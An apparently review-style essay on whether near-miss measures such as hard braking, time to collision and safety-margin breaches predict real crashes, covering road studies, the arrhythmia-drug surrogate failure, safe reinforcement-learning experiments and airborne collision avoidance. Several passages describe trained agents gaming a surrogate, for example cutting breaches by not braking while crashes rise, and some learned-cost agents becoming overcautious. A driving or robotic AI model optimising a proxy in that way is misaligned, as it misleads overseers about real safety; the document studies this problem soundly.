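| Base 10 | 7% | 0.6% |

If the model uses natural logarithms, as such models usually do, the crash rate is proportional to the braking rate raised to the power of the coefficient. In Virginia, doubling the braking rate would then multiply the crash rate by 2^0.23, or about 1.17.

If every hard-braking event carried the same risk of a crash and no crash came without warning, doubling the events would double the crashes, and the coefficient would be 1. Both estimates are far below that. Measurement error may explain part of the gap, because a month of braking data from a quiet road is a noisy estimate of that road's long-run rate, and such noise pulls a coefficient towards zero. The other variables in the model may also absorb some of the effect, since ramps, for example, cause both braking and crashes.

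In Google's own example, the California coefficient adds little to the predicted crash rate. A stretch of motorway where US-101 meets I-880 had more than 80 crashes in ten years and about 70 times the average rate of hard braking for a California freeway. With a natural logarithm, a coefficient of 0.02 means that a 70-fold difference in braking raises the predicted crash rate by only 9%. The same model predicts about 3.5 times as high a crash rate for any segment with a ramp as for one without, so most of the predicted danger at this merge comes from the ramp, although hard braking does identify the merge as dangerous.

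The gap between the states is too large to be chance, because the standard errors are only 0.02 and 0.007. Li and colleagues suggest that it comes from differences in traffic, roads and local driving habits. An engineer who used the Virginia result to predict the effect of doubling hard braking in California would overstate it about twelvefold. The results differ this much even though both datasets come from people driving on American roads and using the same software, so a conversion rate measured on human drivers may be even less accurate for a trained agent.

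A study of New Jersey motorways, *Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk* (2026), found that each extra harsh-braking event on a one-mile segment was associated with about 1% more crashes. It used a lower braking threshold, about 1.8 m/s², and a count of events instead of the logarithm of a rate. Under that model, doubling from 10 events to 20 adds about 10% to expected crashes, but doubling from 100 to 200 multiplies them by about 2.7, so there is no single figure to compare with Google's. An engineer could not transfer either result without knowing how the other study counted braking events.

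Like the roadside studies, these regressions compare places. Arora and Li say that their results do not cover the risk of driving behaviour independent of location. A dangerous merge causes both hard braking and crashes, so a driver who learns to brake less sharply there may leave the merge just as dangerous.

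## Interventions: when the surrogate improves, does harm fall?

A link between near misses and crashes across roads or drivers does not show what will happen when a driver's behavior changes. People who carry cigarette lighters get lung cancer more often than people who don't, but taking their lighters away would not prevent cancer. Training is an intervention that changes how a car drives so that it has fewer near misses on the same roads. A designer who relies on a margin constraint needs to know whether such changes also reduce crashes.

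### Situation, response and outcome

In the causal model of Davis and colleagues, training could affect crashes by changing the background conditions u, such as speeds and gaps, or the evasive action x. The evasive action is usually how hard somebody brakes, and it depends partly on u. Together, u and x determine the outcome y(u, x), and a crash occurs when y falls below a critical value.

In one of their examples, a driver follows another car, which brakes to a halt. The rear driver avoids a crash if

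v₂r + v₂²/2a₂ ≤ v₂h + v₁²/2a₁.

The left side is the distance the rear car covers while its driver reacts (for r seconds) and then brakes (at a₂). The right side is the distance available, the following gap of h seconds plus the front car's stopping distance. Suppose both cars are doing 30 m/s, the gap is 1.5 seconds and the front car brakes at 6 m/s². A rear driver who reacts after 1 second must brake at 5 m/s² or more, and one who reacts after 2 seconds must brake at 7.5 m/s² or more.

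The weakest response that avoids a crash is a natural measure of how severe a situation is. If the possible responses run from x₁ (weakest) to xₙ (strongest), then

P(crash) = Σⱼ P(xⱼ is the weakest response that works) × P(response is weaker than xⱼ in such a situation),

plus the probability of situations that no response can save. Davis and colleagues define a "close encounter" as an event without a crash in which the next weaker response would have caused one. For situations that need xⱼ, the number of crashes per close encounter is therefore

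P(response is weaker than xⱼ) ÷ P(response is exactly xⱼ).

This ratio depends only on how the driver responds. The table below uses invented figures, and every situation in it needs at least moderate braking.

| | Before training | After, same braking habits | After, worse braking habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Car brakes hard | 9,000 | 4,500 | 4,950 |
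| Car brakes moderately (close encounter) | 990 | 495 | 30 |
| Car brakes too little (crash) | 10 | 5 | 20 |

In the last column, training has halved the dangerous situations and cut close encounters by 97%, but crashes have doubled. This could happen if an automated car braked hard for everything it detected but didn't brake for anything it missed. Its close encounters would make it look much better than the car in the middle column, even though that car crashes a quarter as often.

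In the motorway events that Davis and colleagues reconstructed, drivers who avoided a crash had braked only slightly harder than they needed to. In the mildest case, the driver braked at 2.0 m/s² when 1.9 would have been enough. In the most severe, the driver braked at 5.3 when 5.2 would have been enough, though both of those estimates are uncertain by about 0.5. The three drivers who crashed had generally braked much harder, because their situations required even harder braking than they managed. Hard braking was therefore correlated with crashing, but training a car to brake gently would cause more crashes.

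The choice of surrogate determines which part of the model a constraint acts on. According to *In search of surrogate safety indicators for vulnerable road users*, the lowest time to collision (TTC) and post-encroachment time (PET) measure the outcome, which depends on both the situation and the response. Measures of hard braking capture only the response, so an agent can improve its score by not braking when it should. The Swedish technique's TTC at the start of evasive action comes closer to measuring the situation, but it can't be calculated when nobody reacts. The review also describes an index for cars following one another that Kuang, Qu and Wang (2015) based on the causal model. The index estimates both the situation and the chance of escaping it, but the reviewers found no study validating it.

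### Junctions that engineers rebuilt

When road engineers rebuild a junction, they can count conflicts and crashes before and after. The crash counts can mislead because engineers usually choose junctions with unusually many crashes, and the Federal Highway Administration warns that crashes at such places would probably fall even if nobody did anything. A junction that averages four crashes a year but had eight last year will probably have about four next year, which can look like a 50% improvement. Careful studies correct for this with statistical models or untreated comparison sites.

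Sacchi, Sayed and de Leur (2013) compared a conflict-based and a crash-based evaluation of the same kind of treatment, the right-turn "smart channel", which is a slip lane that meets the cross street at about 70 degrees. The *Community Road Safety Toolkit* explains that the tighter turn slows drivers and lets them see the cross street without looking sharply over their left shoulder. It gives a 56.3% reduction in crashes for the design. In *Before and after traffic safety evaluations using computer vision techniques*, Autey (2012) used automated video analysis to measure conflicts at three rebuilt sites and one untreated site in British Columbia. Conflicts per hour fell by 51% and their average severity by 41%.

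The two results are close, though they may not come from the same junctions. If they are comparable, crashes per conflict fell by about 11%, which is consistent with the remaining conflicts being milder.

Tarek Sayed, of the University of British Columbia, reports a similar comparison for longer left-turn bays, the lanes where drivers wait to turn left. Recorded crashes fell by 56.2%. Applying extreme value theory to the conflicts alone gave an estimated reduction of 63.9%. For every 100 crashes before the change, about 44 remained, compared with the estimated 36. That is about 21% more crashes than expected, which is good agreement by the standards of this field.

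These are the most encouraging results for near misses as a surrogate, because they concern changes and not just differences between places. However, the researchers are closely connected. Sayed worked on both comparisons, and Autey wrote his thesis at the same university. *A systematic review of traffic conflict-based safety measures* (2021) lists the scarcity of validation studies among the field's critical gaps. Smart channels also probably improve both parts of the causal model, the situation and the response, since drivers arrive more slowly and see more. If so, studying them cannot show what happens when one part improves and the other gets worse.

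Traffic signals are a harder case because they replace one type of crash with another. *Safety Effect of Intersection Signalization* (2023) cites American studies in which new signals reduced right-angle crashes by 34–77% but increased rear-end crashes by 38–58%. One of these studies, of 45 rural junctions, found 44% fewer crashes overall. The studies counted only crashes, but conflicts could rise even as crashes fall. Suppose a junction has 100 rear-end conflicts and 10 right-angle conflicts a day, and a right-angle conflict is 100 times as likely as a rear-end conflict to end in a crash. If signals increase rear-end conflicts to 150 and reduce right-angle conflicts to 5, total conflicts rise by 41% while crashes fall by 41%.

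Removing these signals would reduce conflicts by 29% and increase crashes by 69%. As in the Kansas City data, only the mixture of conflicts changes. In *Application of Extreme Value Theory for Before-After Road Safety Analysis*, Zheng and Sayed recommend basing such comparisons on the more serious conflicts, which have more in common with crashes. This would help if a severity threshold removed most of the harmless rear-end conflicts, but counting each type of conflict separately would address the problem more directly.

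### Prentice's criteria

Medical researchers have tested surrogates more thoroughly, because a trial that waits for patients to die is slow and expensive. They would rather measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set a strict standard for surrogates. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint, such as death.

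He turned this into two conditions. The first is that a patient's death rate depends on the surrogate's history. The second is that, once that history is known, it does not depend on the treatment:

death rate(surrogate history, treatment) = death rate(surrogate history).

For a car, the second condition requires two policies with the same record of breaches to have the same crash rate. The worse braking habits in the table above violate it.

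Prentice's example of breast cancer screening shows how hard the criterion is to satisfy. Researchers would like to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. The "advanced" category must be broad enough that cancers outside it carry almost no risk of death, but narrow enough that women diagnosed with advanced cancer face the same risk of death whether or not they had screening.

The threshold for a safety margin involves the same trade-off. With a time-to-collision threshold of 5 seconds, few crashes would come without warning, but the breaches would range from trivial to severe, and a new policy could change the proportion of each. With a threshold of half a second, the breaches would be more alike, but more crashes would come without useful warning. There may be no threshold that solves both problems.

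Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might work for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol, because those may prevent heart disease in another way. Similarly, a near-miss count that correctly ranks two junction designs may not correctly rank two driving policies. Even a surrogate that is valid by his definition shows only whether a treatment affects the true endpoint, not necessarily by how much. A designer who has to keep crashes below a set limit needs to know the size of the effect.

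A later paper by Molenberghs and a co-author restates the criteria as four conditions:

- The treatment affects the true endpoint.
- The treatment affects the surrogate.
- The surrogate predicts the true endpoint.
- Given the surrogate, the treatment has no further effect on the true endpoint.

Checking the first and last of these requires data on deaths under the treatment itself, and a trial with that data doesn't need a surrogate. Researchers can validate a surrogate only in such trials, and must then assume that it works for the next treatment. They can support that assumption by checking across many trials whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on survival. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* calls this "trial-level" surrogacy, a much stronger property than prognosis, which means only that patients with better surrogate readings tend to live longer.

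### The drugs that suppressed the warning sign

A treatment can improve a surrogate that is positively linked to health and still do harm. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives a class of heart drugs as an example.

After a heart attack, people often have extra, early heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress these beats, so it was reasonable to hope that they would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in patients who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms.

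According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors had recruited 2,309 patients by the end of March 1989. They first gave each patient one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) and used a portable heart monitor to check whether the extra beats decreased. The beats decreased in 1,727 patients, and only these patients entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo. The drug had therefore already improved the surrogate in every patient who received it in the main trial.

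After an average of 10 months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking matching placebos (3.0%). The death rate was 2.5 times as high with the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped giving both. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients in less than a year.

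The final analysis, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), breaks these deaths down by cause:

| Cause of death | On drug | On placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not related to the heart | 3 | 5 |

The drugs were meant to prevent the deaths in the first row. The same analysis found no difference between the groups in nonfatal events, including fainting, dangerous fast rhythms, angina and further heart attacks. A doctor who followed only these near misses would have thought the groups equally healthy. Although the drugs had improved the surrogate, they had more than doubled the death rate. The investigators did not know how the drugs caused the extra deaths.

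The trial continued with moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the investigators changed the entry rules to enrol patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias, who presumably had the most to gain. Veeva's registry record, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, states that they stopped this part early too, in August 1991, because of excess deaths.

One set of drugs cannot show how often surrogates fail, and a drug affects the body in more ways than a margin constraint affects a car. But the selection method is worryingly similar. The doctors kept a patient on a drug if it reduced the warning sign, just as a training algorithm keeps changes to a policy if they reduce breaches, and neither method checks what else the change does. An optimiser may also search through millions of changes, whereas the doctors chose among three drugs.

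### Conditions for trusting a surrogate after training

VanderWeele identified ways the paradox can arise, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* rephrases them as questions. Might the treatment harm people by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Might a common cause explain the link between the surrogate and the outcome? Might the treatment improve the surrogate in some people while the surrogate matters only for others? Researchers have more reason to trust the surrogate if they can answer "probably not" to each question, although the answers are matters of judgement.

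For a retrained car, these questions and the earlier criteria give five conditions. Traffic researchers have tested them to very different degrees.

| Condition | Evidence from human traffic |
|---|---|
| More breaches go with more crashes | Many studies find this, though the link is often weak |
| Traffic volume and other common causes do not explain the link | In the larger roadside samples, the link shrank greatly once researchers allowed for traffic |
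| The change removes breaches that would have led to crashes | Doubtful for total counts, since the risk per conflict varied almost 500-fold between types in Kansas City |
| The car responds to danger as well as before, and has no new crashes without warning | Studies have compared how conflicts and crashes unfold, but not under an old and a new way of driving |
| Earlier changes that reduced breaches also reduced crashes | Supported for smart channels and longer left-turn bays |

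The fourth condition matters most for a learning agent, but the road evidence covers it least. Rebuilding a junction doesn't change drivers' reflexes or their fear of crashing, whereas training can change how a car responds.

A designer could test the condition by comparing crashes per breach under the old and new policies, but this requires many crashes. Suppose the old policy crashes once in 1,000 breaches and the new one crashes twice as often per breach. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the designer needs about 25,000 breaches from each policy, including about 25 crashes by the old one and 50 by the new. Detecting a doubling of the crash rate per kilometre would take about as many crashes, so the surrogate does not reduce the number of crashes needed to evaluate the policy under test. It reduces the number needed for later policies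 only if the result also holds for them, and each round of training gives a new reason to doubt that it does.

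## Experiments: agents trained on closeness and agents trained on harm

In a simulator, a researcher can train two agents that differ only in what they are penalised for, let both crash any number of times, and count the crashes. Few researchers have run that comparison without complications. Most experiments change several things at once, or penalise an event that does no damage even inside the simulation.

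### Intrinsic fear in five games

Lipton and colleagues tested their fear penalty against an ordinary deep Q-network in five games. They designed the simplest, Adventure Seeker, to make a network forget. A player stands on a slope at a position between 0 and 1 and moves 0.01 uphill or downhill each turn, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward each turn equals the position, but a player who goes past the top falls off and the run ends. The ordinary network quickly learned to avoid falling, but with more training it began to walk uphill from every position and kept falling off.

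The fear agents treated the last five steps before a fall as dangerous and lost up to 40 points for being there, while the most they could earn in a turn was 1 point. All of them stopped falling within 14 runs. They probably gave up little reward, since five steps cover only about the top 5% of the slope.

In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns 1 point per step. Lipton and colleagues first tried a short fear radius. In some training runs the agent survived for millions of steps, but in others it failed repeatedly. In the bad runs, the fear model gave non-zero scores to exactly the five moves before each failure, when it was too late to save the pole. In the better runs, it often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5, which marked mildly dangerous states as well as hopeless ones. With a radius of 20 steps, the fear agents did far better than the ordinary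 network.

Five steps of warning were enough on the slope, where the player can turn round at once, but not for a falling pole.

The other three games were Atari games, in which each lost life counted as a catastrophe. The fear radius was 5 steps and the maximum penalty was 0.5 points.

| Game | Lives lost, compared with the ordinary network | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | About the same | Higher |
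| Asteroids | Fewer | Higher |
| Freeway | No clear comparison | Ordinary network scored nothing; fear agent learned to score |

Lipton and colleagues suspect that the Seaquest agent accepted deaths in exchange for points. They do not report how often any agent entered the danger zone, so nobody can calculate a conversion rate from these games.

The comparison is a flawed test of closeness against harm. When a catastrophe ends a run, the fear agent also receives the full penalty for the catastrophe itself, whereas the ordinary network only loses its future rewards. Lipton and colleagues argue that a large penalty on catastrophes alone would not help, because the network would forget it, but they show no results for an agent trained that way. Their best evidence that the danger zone itself matters is that replaying catastrophes to the ordinary network more often, which should reduce forgetting,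 brought no improvement.

### A large enough penalty on harm

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the opposite approach, penalizing only the outcome, but heavily enough to matter. Their first task was a small grid with a square of lava and a goal worth 1 point. The agent lost 0.1 points for each step, and a quarter of the time a random move replaced the one it chose. They trained agents with lava penalties from 0 to 5 points. Agents with small penalties kept ending up in the lava, while large penalties slowed learning. An agent that estimated the penalty for itself, from the highest and lowest values it had seen, struck a good balance between avoiding the lava and learning quickly.

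The harder test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. A robot drives to a goal on a flat surface scattered with hazards, and sensors measure its distance from them. Nangue Tasse and colleagues changed the rules so that touching a hazard ended the run with a reward of −1. They compared an ordinary learner, two constrained learners with a cost budget of zero, and a learner that replaced the −1 with its own estimate of the Minmax penalty. They trained each method ten times.

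The first three learned to collect reward quickly on short, risky routes that usually ended in a hazard. The constrained learners did this even with a budget of zero. The learner with the larger penalty failed far less often and still reached the goal, but it collected less reward. This was partly because the task rewards the robot for moving towards the goal, and detours interrupt that movement.

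An outcome penalty can therefore work without a penalty for closeness. It helped that failures were common, because the agent had many to learn from. An agent that crashes a merging car once in 100,000 attempts has almost no failures to learn from.

### What the benchmarks count as a cost

A "failure" in that experiment meant the robot had entered a marked zone, which is not really harm. Safety Gym's hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through. In the original task nothing breaks, the run continues, and each step inside a circle adds to the cost. The experiment is still a fair test of how large a penalty should be, because an algorithm works the same way whether or not the penalised event is harmful.

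Many standard tasks are like this. The definitions below come from Chirra and colleagues, who used tasks from Safety Gym's successor, Safety-Gymnasium, and from two papers on new algorithms, *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) and *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

| Task | What adds to the cost |
|---|---|
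| Circle, Blocked Swimmer, Biased Pendulum | Being in a forbidden position |
| Half Cheetah, Hopper, Walker and other speed-limited walking robots | Each step above a speed limit |
| Goal and Push | Contact with hazards or obstacles |
| Multi-agent "collision" cost in *Coordination Graphs* | Two agents less than 0.2 units apart |
| SMARTS driving simulator | 10 points for a crash, leaving the road or driving the wrong way |

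Only the last of these mainly counts harm, and even it assigns the same cost to a crash as to driving on the wrong side of the road. The cost in the fourth row counts a "collision" when two agents are within a set distance of each other. It ignores the agents' size, which affects whether they actually touch.

In the Goal task, Chirra and colleagues allowed a cost of 40 per run, and the best run of a standard constrained learner used 34. That may be fine because the cost measures time spent in a marked zone, though it would be appalling if each unit were an injured pedestrian. Similarly, the speed-limited robots have a budget of 5 per 1,000 steps, so they are allowed to exceed the speed limit 0.5% of the time.

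When a paper reports that an algorithm "reduced violations by 80%" on these tasks, it has usually shown that the algorithm can stay within a margin budget. This provides no evidence about whether fewer breaches lead to less harm. The simulation often contains no harm to count, so the conversion rate from breaches to harm is undefined.

### The same robot with and without a closeness penalty

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) reports the most direct comparison so far. A simulated robot arm has to reach a target without hitting two pillars that it cannot sense. The pillars stand in roughly the same places every time, drifting a little at random, so the arm can learn where they are, but only from the penalties it receives.

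Every agent paid a penalty for collisions and a small cost for each step. Some also paid for being close. If d is the distance from a pillar's surface in millimetres, the closeness penalty was proportional to

((80 − d) ÷ 80)² for d between 0 and 80, and zero beyond that.

The penalty is at its full value at the surface, a quarter of that at 40 mm, and zero at 80 mm.

Agents without the closeness penalty learned to pass within 9.6 mm of the pillars. This worked at the training radius of 30 mm. Hao then tested the agents on thicker pillars, with radii up to 55 mm. The extra 25 mm put the learned path about 15 mm inside the pillar, and fewer than 10% of attempts reached the target without a collision. Agents with the closeness penalty kept 47.9 mm away, so they still cleared the thickest pillars by about 23 mm, and their success rate stayed above 88%. They also stopped colliding during training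 at least eight times sooner, but their paths were about 19% longer.

A larger penalty on collisions did not have the same effect. When Hao made the penalty 25 to 50 times larger, only one or two agents out of ten learned to keep a margin. This makes sense because an agent that already avoids nearly every collision rarely receives the penalty, whatever its size.

These results are consistent with the theory that a perfect learner needs no margin, because that theory assumes the agent will work in the world it trained in, and Hao changed the pillars after training. If the pillars had varied in thickness during training, the collision penalty alone might have taught the arm to keep further away. Hao left this variation out to test the agent on sizes it had never encountered. The experiment shows that a margin can protect against a change the designer left out of training, provided the change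 is smaller than the margin.

Counting breaches would have hidden the difference between the two kinds of agent. At 47.9 mm, where the penalty is only 16% of its maximum, the safer agents were still well inside the 80 mm zone. Both kinds would therefore have breached the threshold on most attempts that took them past a pillar, and the breaches would have differed only in depth.

### Junctions and merges

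Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2017), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, varied the size of the closeness penalty for a simulated car crossing a junction as another car approached. They counted a collision whenever both cars were within a set distance of the crossing point, such as 10 m, so a "collision" here is also a zone breach. They ran 720 trials at each setting. The task cost is lower when the car crosses more efficiently.

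| Weight on the closeness penalty | Collisions | Task cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 614 (85%) | 5.06 |
| 10 | 32 (4%) | 9.87 |
| 20 | 81 (11%) | 9.96 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 10 cut collisions by 95% and nearly doubled the task cost. Raising it to 20 made collisions more common again, perhaps because the stronger penalty made a good policy harder to find.

They also compared a smooth closeness penalty with a penalty on the predicted probability of a collision. In both versions, the algorithm did not try any policy whose predicted risk was above 10%. With the closeness penalty, there were 8 collisions in 412 trials and the task cost was 9.19. With the probability penalty, there were 12 collisions in 327 trials and the task cost was 8.75. The difference in collisions could easily be due to chance. When an agent has a good model of what will happen next, it may matter little which penalty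 is used.

Tomashevskiy's 2026 merging study is unusual in reporting both closeness and crashes. His distance-based cost controls only the filter described earlier, not the training. Across four driving tasks, the filter cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. In the merging task with the most changeable traffic, the rate fell only from 2.5% to 2.0%. He gives no figures for reward, so the filtered cars may have been much slower.

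His closeness figures look unreliable. In three of the four merging settings, the unfiltered car's collision rates are 0.1231, 0.1992 and 0.0254, and its minimum distances are 12.31, 19.92 and 25.41. Two different quantities are unlikely to share digits by chance, so the tables probably contain an error. The earlier example of two closeness measures disagreeing used these distances, so it is weak evidence. It is unclear which set of numbers is wrong, so the collision rates may be unreliable too.

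Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, trained groups of cars to merge using a cost that, like Lian and colleagues', covers both crashes and closeness. It adds a term for crashes to a term of 1 ÷ TTC for the nearest vehicles in front and behind, whenever the gap is closing. Before weighting, a TTC of 2 seconds adds 0.5 and a TTC of 4 seconds adds 0.25. In dense traffic, their cars crashed 56% less often than the best competing method's and had a 66% higher success rate. But Teng and colleagues also changed how the method divides credit and blame among the cars, so the result does not show how much either term contributed.

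### Which margin to train on

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents trained with different margin costs. Each agent has to steer a simulated car round an obstacle on a slippery road and return to its lane. One cost depends on the car's present margin, which combines its distance from the obstacle with its stability. The other depends on the worst margin the car can expect over the next few moments if it steers as well as possible. The researchers estimated this worst margin from more than 300 test drives by professional drivers. Both agents also received a penalty for crashing.

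Neither agent hit the obstacle, but the agent with the present-moment cost completed the manoeuvre in only 70% of runs, compared with 100% for the other. Completing it meant passing the obstacle and reaching a point further on without leaving the road or turning too far. A run could therefore count as "collision-free" even if the car slid off the road, which in real driving might be as bad as hitting the obstacle.

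These percentages appear to come from one run for each of ten random seeds, so the difference between seven successes and ten could be due to chance. Ten runs without a collision are also compatible with a true collision rate as high as 26%. Jiang and colleagues then tested the better policy in a real car against a conventional controller and report that the policy kept larger margins and slid less. These are again measures of closeness to harm.

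For robots that are meant to touch people, distance alone cannot define safety. *ContactRL* (2025) treats contact as unsafe when the force exceeds 50 newtons. A robot rewarded only for reaching its target exceeded this limit in 52% of test runs. Adding a term for force reduced the figure to 13% without lowering the reward or slowing the robot. Also adding terms for jerky movement and for the robot's approach to the person reduced it to 0.2%, with the fastest safe completion time. The force term is close to a penalty on the outcome, and the other two act earlier, so combining the two kinds of penalty worked better here than penalizing the outcome alone. Too much weight on force made the robot overcautious.

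The choice of margin also affects systems that learn from recorded driving instead of trial and error. In *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026), a planner trained with a new safety-margin objective had a collision rate of 0.07%, compared with 0.12% for one trained with an older collision penalty. The test checks planned paths against recordings of real traffic, in which the other cars cannot react to the plan.

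### Costs learned from labels on whole runs

Chirra and colleagues developed a method that learns a cost from an evaluator's labels. On seven tasks, they tested it with a single label for each whole run. Labels this coarse make the algorithm more likely to mark safe states as unsafe. Suppose 70% of early runs are unsafe. Every run passes through the same starting position, so that position appears more often in unsafe runs than in safe ones, and the algorithm marks it as unsafe. The agent then receives a penalty for being there. The error shrinks as the agent produces more safe runs, or if the evaluator labels shorter segments.

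The table compares agents trained on the learned cost with a standard constrained learner that was given the true cost. All six tasks had one label per run.

| Task | Reward, as a share of the known-cost result | Violations, learned cost | Violations, known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 80% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Car Circle | 65% | 0.54% | 0.84% |
| Half Cheetah | 76% | 0.06% | 0.42% |
| Hopper | 83% | 0.29% | 0.19% |
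| Walker | 94% | 0.05% | 0.16% |
| Blocked Swimmer | 71% | 0.01% | 3.91% |

The agents with the learned cost earned less in every task and had fewer violations in four of the six, which is what overcaution would produce. But Chirra and colleagues compared their own average with the other method's best run, which exaggerates the gap in reward. Some of the lost reward must also have another cause, because their agents still earned only about half as much as the known-cost learner in the two Push tasks, where the evaluator labelled every step and this kind of error should disappear.

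They also tried to correct the error in Car Circle by raising the budget, and the agent performed better the more they raised it. But a designer does not know how much the learned cost overstates the true one, and raising the budget by more than that amount may let the agent exceed its real limit.

A cruder use of labels can make an agent far more cautious. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023) sorts whole runs into good and bad and trains the agent to imitate the good ones, without estimating a cost for each state. When Chirra and colleagues ran this method on Half Cheetah with labels alone, it had no violations and scored 257 points, compared with 2,498 for its best run with the true cost. But in Point Circle, the version with labels alone broke the limit 35% of the time, so coarse labels do not always make an agent cautious.

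A script with access to the true cost generated all these labels. People would make mistakes and disagree with one another, and Chirra and colleagues leave testing with human labels to future work.

### Measuring the conversion rate in a simulator

Researchers can use a simulator to test whether training changes the conversion rate, because they can count breaches and crashes under each policy. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) contains a small example in reverse, in which agents learn to cause crashes with a car under test. The agents earn rewards for collisions, getting close and a short TTC, and the researchers removed the last two rewards one at a time.

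| Rewards | TTC below 3 s | Collision score | Collision score ÷ TTC figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 10.04% | 0.71 | 0.071 |
| Without the TTC reward | 7.06% | 0.51 | 0.072 |
| Without the closeness reward | 9.41% | 0.40 | 0.043 |

Removing the TTC reward reduced breaches and collisions by about 30% each, so the conversion rate hardly changed. Removing the closeness reward reduced breaches by only 6% but collisions by 44%. Comparing the first and last rows by TTC would therefore miss most of the difference in collisions. The collision scores vary between runs by 0.20 to 0.27 either way, so these ratios are rough. Still, they suggest that a conversion rate can stay nearly the same after one change in training and fall by 40% after another.

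A thorough version of this experiment would train the merging car under several margin budgets, freeze each policy, and run it until it had crashed about 50 times. At one crash in 100,000 merges, that takes 5 million simulated merges per policy. Simulating that many merges takes a lot of computing, and running them on a real road is impossible. None of the experiments above recorded nearly that many crashes at such a low rate.

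Even then, the conversion rate would describe only the simulated world. It depends partly on how other drivers respond to a bad merge, and the simulated drivers in Liu and colleagues' study crashed thousands of times too often at some junctions and never at others. Most of these simulators also calculate the margin from the exact positions of every object, whereas a real car estimates it from sensors that sometimes miss a pedestrian altogether. A crash that follows is harm without warning, which a simulator with perfect sensors cannot produce. A designer has good reason not to rely on the conversion rate if it rises with training even in a simulator, but a rate that stays constant there could still rise on the road.

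## Deployed systems: aircraft and automated cars

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that engineers optimised against near misses, because collisions between jets are too rare to learn from. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate at about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours. The world's jets fly a little over 75 million hours a year, so observing 100 collisions would take almost 900 years.

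### Penalising near collisions in the air

After two mid-air collisions over California, in 1978 and 1986, the United States required large aircraft to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). TCAS warns pilots about nearby aircraft and, if necessary, tells them to climb or descend. It projects both flight paths as straight lines and applies a long list of hand-written rules. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), looks up its advice in a table of penalty scores that engineers computed in advance. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as TCAS's replacement in September 2018.

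ACAS X assigns its largest penalty to a near mid-air collision, which *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) defines as two aircraft coming within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 1 in 10 of these events is a collision. This definition lets a simulator treat each aircraft as a point.

The fraction of near collisions that become collisions is probably more stable for aircraft than any equivalent fraction for road traffic. Two aircraft closing at 500 ft per second cover the last 500 ft in one second, and TCAS is designed on the assumption that pilots take five seconds to respond. Evasive action at that point would come too late, so whether the aircraft collide depends on the flight paths they are already on. The fraction could still change somewhat, because the penalty is the same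 for a vertical miss of 99 ft as for a direct hit.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, give the costs for an early version, which they chose "somewhat arbitrarily":

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| Alerting the pilot | 0.01 |
| Reversing the advice (from climb to descend, or the other way) | 0.01 |
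| Strengthening the advice | 0.009 |
| Each second without an alert | −0.0001 |

At these costs, an alert is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than about one percentage point. Suppose an alert would cut the probability from 5% to 1%. Staying silent has an expected cost of 0.05, while alerting has an expected cost of 0.02 (0.01 for the alert and 0.01 for the remaining risk), so the system alerts. If the alert would cut the probability only from 1.5% to 1%, staying silent has an expected cost of 0.015, which is less than 0.02, so the system stays silent. One near collision costs as much as 100 alerts, and there are at least ten near collisions per collision, so the system will issue 1,000 alerts or more to prevent one collision.

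Pilots may stop trusting a system that interrupts them too often with needless alerts, and an unnecessary climb can bring an aircraft close to a third one. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that in some situations more than 80% of TCAS alerts came during normal procedures with no risk of collision. About half of all recorded alerts involved aircraft flying 500 ft apart vertically, as they were supposed to.

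Engineers compute the table by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment of closest approach:

1. They describe an encounter by the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the seconds left until they pass, and the advice already given. Dividing these into steps gives 8.7 million possible states.
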